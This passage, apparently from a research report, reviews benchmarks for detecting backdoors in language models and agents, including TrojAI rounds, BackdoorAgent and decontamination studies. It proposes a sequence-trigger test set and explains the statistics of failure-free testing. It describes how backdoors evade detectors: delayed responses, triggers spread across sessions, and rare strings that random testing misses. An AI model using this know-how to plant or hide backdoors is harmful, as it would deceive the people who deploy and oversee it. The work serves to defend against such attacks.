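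The scoring rule also influenced the detectors. Teams had to state a probability that each model had a backdoor, and the first rule, cross-entropy, heavily penalized confident mistakes. The penalty for giving a clean model a probability of 0.99 was 4.6, compared with 2.3 for 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. TrojAI later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector does well on ROC-AUC if it ranks models correctly, but a buyer still has to decide at what score to reject a model.

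TrojAI's language model round of April 2024 included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors ranked its hidden models perfectly, placing every backdoored model above every clean one. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had made little difference, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Researchers can study this further with *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, a public collection of leftover TrojAI models that includes some with backdoors too weak for the official rounds.

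Another reason the April 2024 backdoors were too easy to find is that a model given the first word of a trigger phrase would complete the rest. After "mercury", for example, it wrote "laboratory thermometer". Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits the same kind of memorisation.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach. Clean models sometimes learned accidental shortcuts that looked like backdoors, which caused persistent false alarms. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, but TrojAI's three language model rounds contained only 194 models, about 1% of the total, with at most 9 billion parameters. TrojAI did not cover language model agents.

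All the triggers in those rounds were fixed words or phrases. The closest TrojAI came to a stateful trigger was a reinforcement learning round called Colorful Memory, with 144 models. The agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. A backdoored agent chooses the wrong one if it passes a certain pattern of wall colours on the way. The pattern is out of sight by the time the agent reaches either object, so the agent has to remember it. This backdoor relies on state carried from earlier steps, but its trigger is a single event rather than a sequence.

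A further experiment suggests that backdoors are harder to detect when the malicious response can be delayed. The evaluators trained linear probes to recognise active backdoors in 40 language models. The best probes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the malicious response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger.

### Test sets for agents

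*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for seven attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites or drive a simulated vehicle. The attacks enter through the agent's planning, its memory or its tools. With GPT models, the average attack success rates were 44% for planning, 78% for memory and 60% for tools. These figures don't show how long a trigger lasts, because the detailed results label them as success rates, although the paper's summary presents them as rates at which triggers persist.

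Each attack in BackdoorAgent introduces a single trigger at one stage, not a series of events, though its effects can spread through later steps. The framework implements every attack as a change to one component of a running agent, which suits tests of monitors better than tests of weight scanners. It measures attack success and task accuracy but not false activation. In a small defence study, Feng and colleagues found that token probabilities, which can reveal backdoors in single replies, only weakly separated clean runs from triggered ones.

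*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, a different team from MERS's) offers a better template for a new test set. The researchers independently vary the trigger, the harmful action, the model that writes the training examples and the fine-tuning method. Nine triggers and seven actions can form 63 backdoors. Each type of trigger also makes the agent produce a distinct recognition phrase, so the researchers can measure whether the agent noticed the trigger even if it doesn't carry out the harmful action. A similar phrase for each step of a sequence would show how far a backdoor had progressed, but the organisers would have to keep these phrases out of the models used to score detectors, because they would give the backdoor away.

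| Test set | Trigger | Spread over turns or sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI language model rounds | Fixed word or phrase | No |
| TrojAI Colorful Memory | Pattern of wall colours | One event, remembered until later |
| BackdoorAgent | One cue at one stage | One cue with lasting effects |
| Huang and colleagues | One condition, such as the language used | No |
| Tong and colleagues | A piece in each of two messages | Yes, over turns |
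| Chain-of-Trigger | Three cues | Yes, within one task |
| Dai and colleagues | Programs with several steps | Yes, over as many as seven sessions |

The last three sets in the table come from papers that mainly demonstrate attacks. None of the sets combines sequence triggers with hidden models for comparing detectors.

### A proposed test

A new test set could fill this gap by varying five properties of the trigger.

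| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of events | 2, 3 or 5 |
| Order | Any order, or fixed |
| Parts | Rare strings, or ordinary events |
| Location of the state | Conversation, memory entry or saved file |
| Reset rule | Progress survives other events, or any wrong event erases it |

These settings allow 72 kinds of backdoor, but nine well-chosen kinds include every pair of settings. With 20 models of each kind, the organisers would need 180 backdoored models. If a detector caught all 20 of one kind, the organisers could be 95% confident that its true detection rate for that kind was at least 86%. This assumes the 20 models are independent examples, which 20 copies of one base model with slightly different training would not be.

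The test also needs about 300 clean models, since a detector that raised no false alarms on them would have a true false-alarm rate below about 1%. The organisers should fine-tune them on similar tasks, with the same events and the same use of saved notes. Some should have harmless behaviour that depends on a sequence of events, such as offering a summary after the third session on a project. Without such models, a detector could score well just by recognising fine-tuning or heavy use of memory.

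Before testing, the organisers should run the full trigger and several near-miss triggers on every backdoored model. A model trained to require a fixed order may accept any order, and the results should reflect what it learned. The organisers should put weak backdoors in a separate group rather than discard them. Near misses also matter when the detector examines inputs or activations. In TrojAI's probe experiment, probes on the model's input layer did well until the evaluators added the last word of the trigger to the clean examples. Those probes then did no better than chance, because they had only been detecting the trigger text. Probes on later layers still worked.

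The organisers would give detector developers some kinds of backdoor to work with and keep others entirely hidden, such as all those that store their state in files. Results from Huang and colleagues show why this matters. They tested a defence in which the defender installs a known backdoor in the hope of overwriting an unknown one. The unknown backdoor survived fully intact in 15 of 115 experiments, but never when both triggers were of the same type, so a test limited to matching types would have missed all 15 failures.

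For each kind of backdoor, the organisers should report detections and false alarms at a threshold that the authors fixed in advance. Suppose a buyer screens 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, with a detector that catches 80% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 8 backdoored models and about 10 clean ones. At 10%, it flags 99 clean ones. For each kind of backdoor, the organisers should also report the computing time, the number of agent sessions and the hours people spend checking alarms per model. For a monitor, they should include the step at which it raises the alarm, because an alarm after the agent has sent the data is too late to stop the theft.

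### What a test without failures proves

If an agent's true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of it completing 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures in n conversations, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

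The conversations must be independent. If the tester runs 100 scripts 30 times each and every repeat of a script gives the same result, the test contains only 100 useful trials and the limit is 3%. For a backdoor that spans sessions, each trial is a whole history of sessions, so grouping 3,000 sessions into histories of five gives 600 trials and a limit of 0.5% per history. Even at the 0.1% limit, a service with a million conversations a day could have up to 1,000 failures daily.

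The limit also applies only to conversations drawn in the same way as the test conversations, and an attacker doesn't draw conversations at random. Suppose a backdoor responds to one string of five lower-case letters, out of 11.9 million possibilities. If each test conversation contains one random string, 3,000 conversations have about a 0.025% chance of including the right one. A backdoored agent would therefore almost always pass the test, then fail almost every time the attacker typed the string. A tester who thought there was a 1% chance that the agent had this backdoor should still put the chance at almost exactly 1% after the agent passes. With a longer sequence, passing would be even less informative.

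Adding more conversations of the same kind would help very little. The organisers could instead ask a separate team to build backdoors after reading how the detector works, and measure what fraction get past it. That fraction would show how well the detector works against people trying to defeat it, though only those with similar skill and resources.
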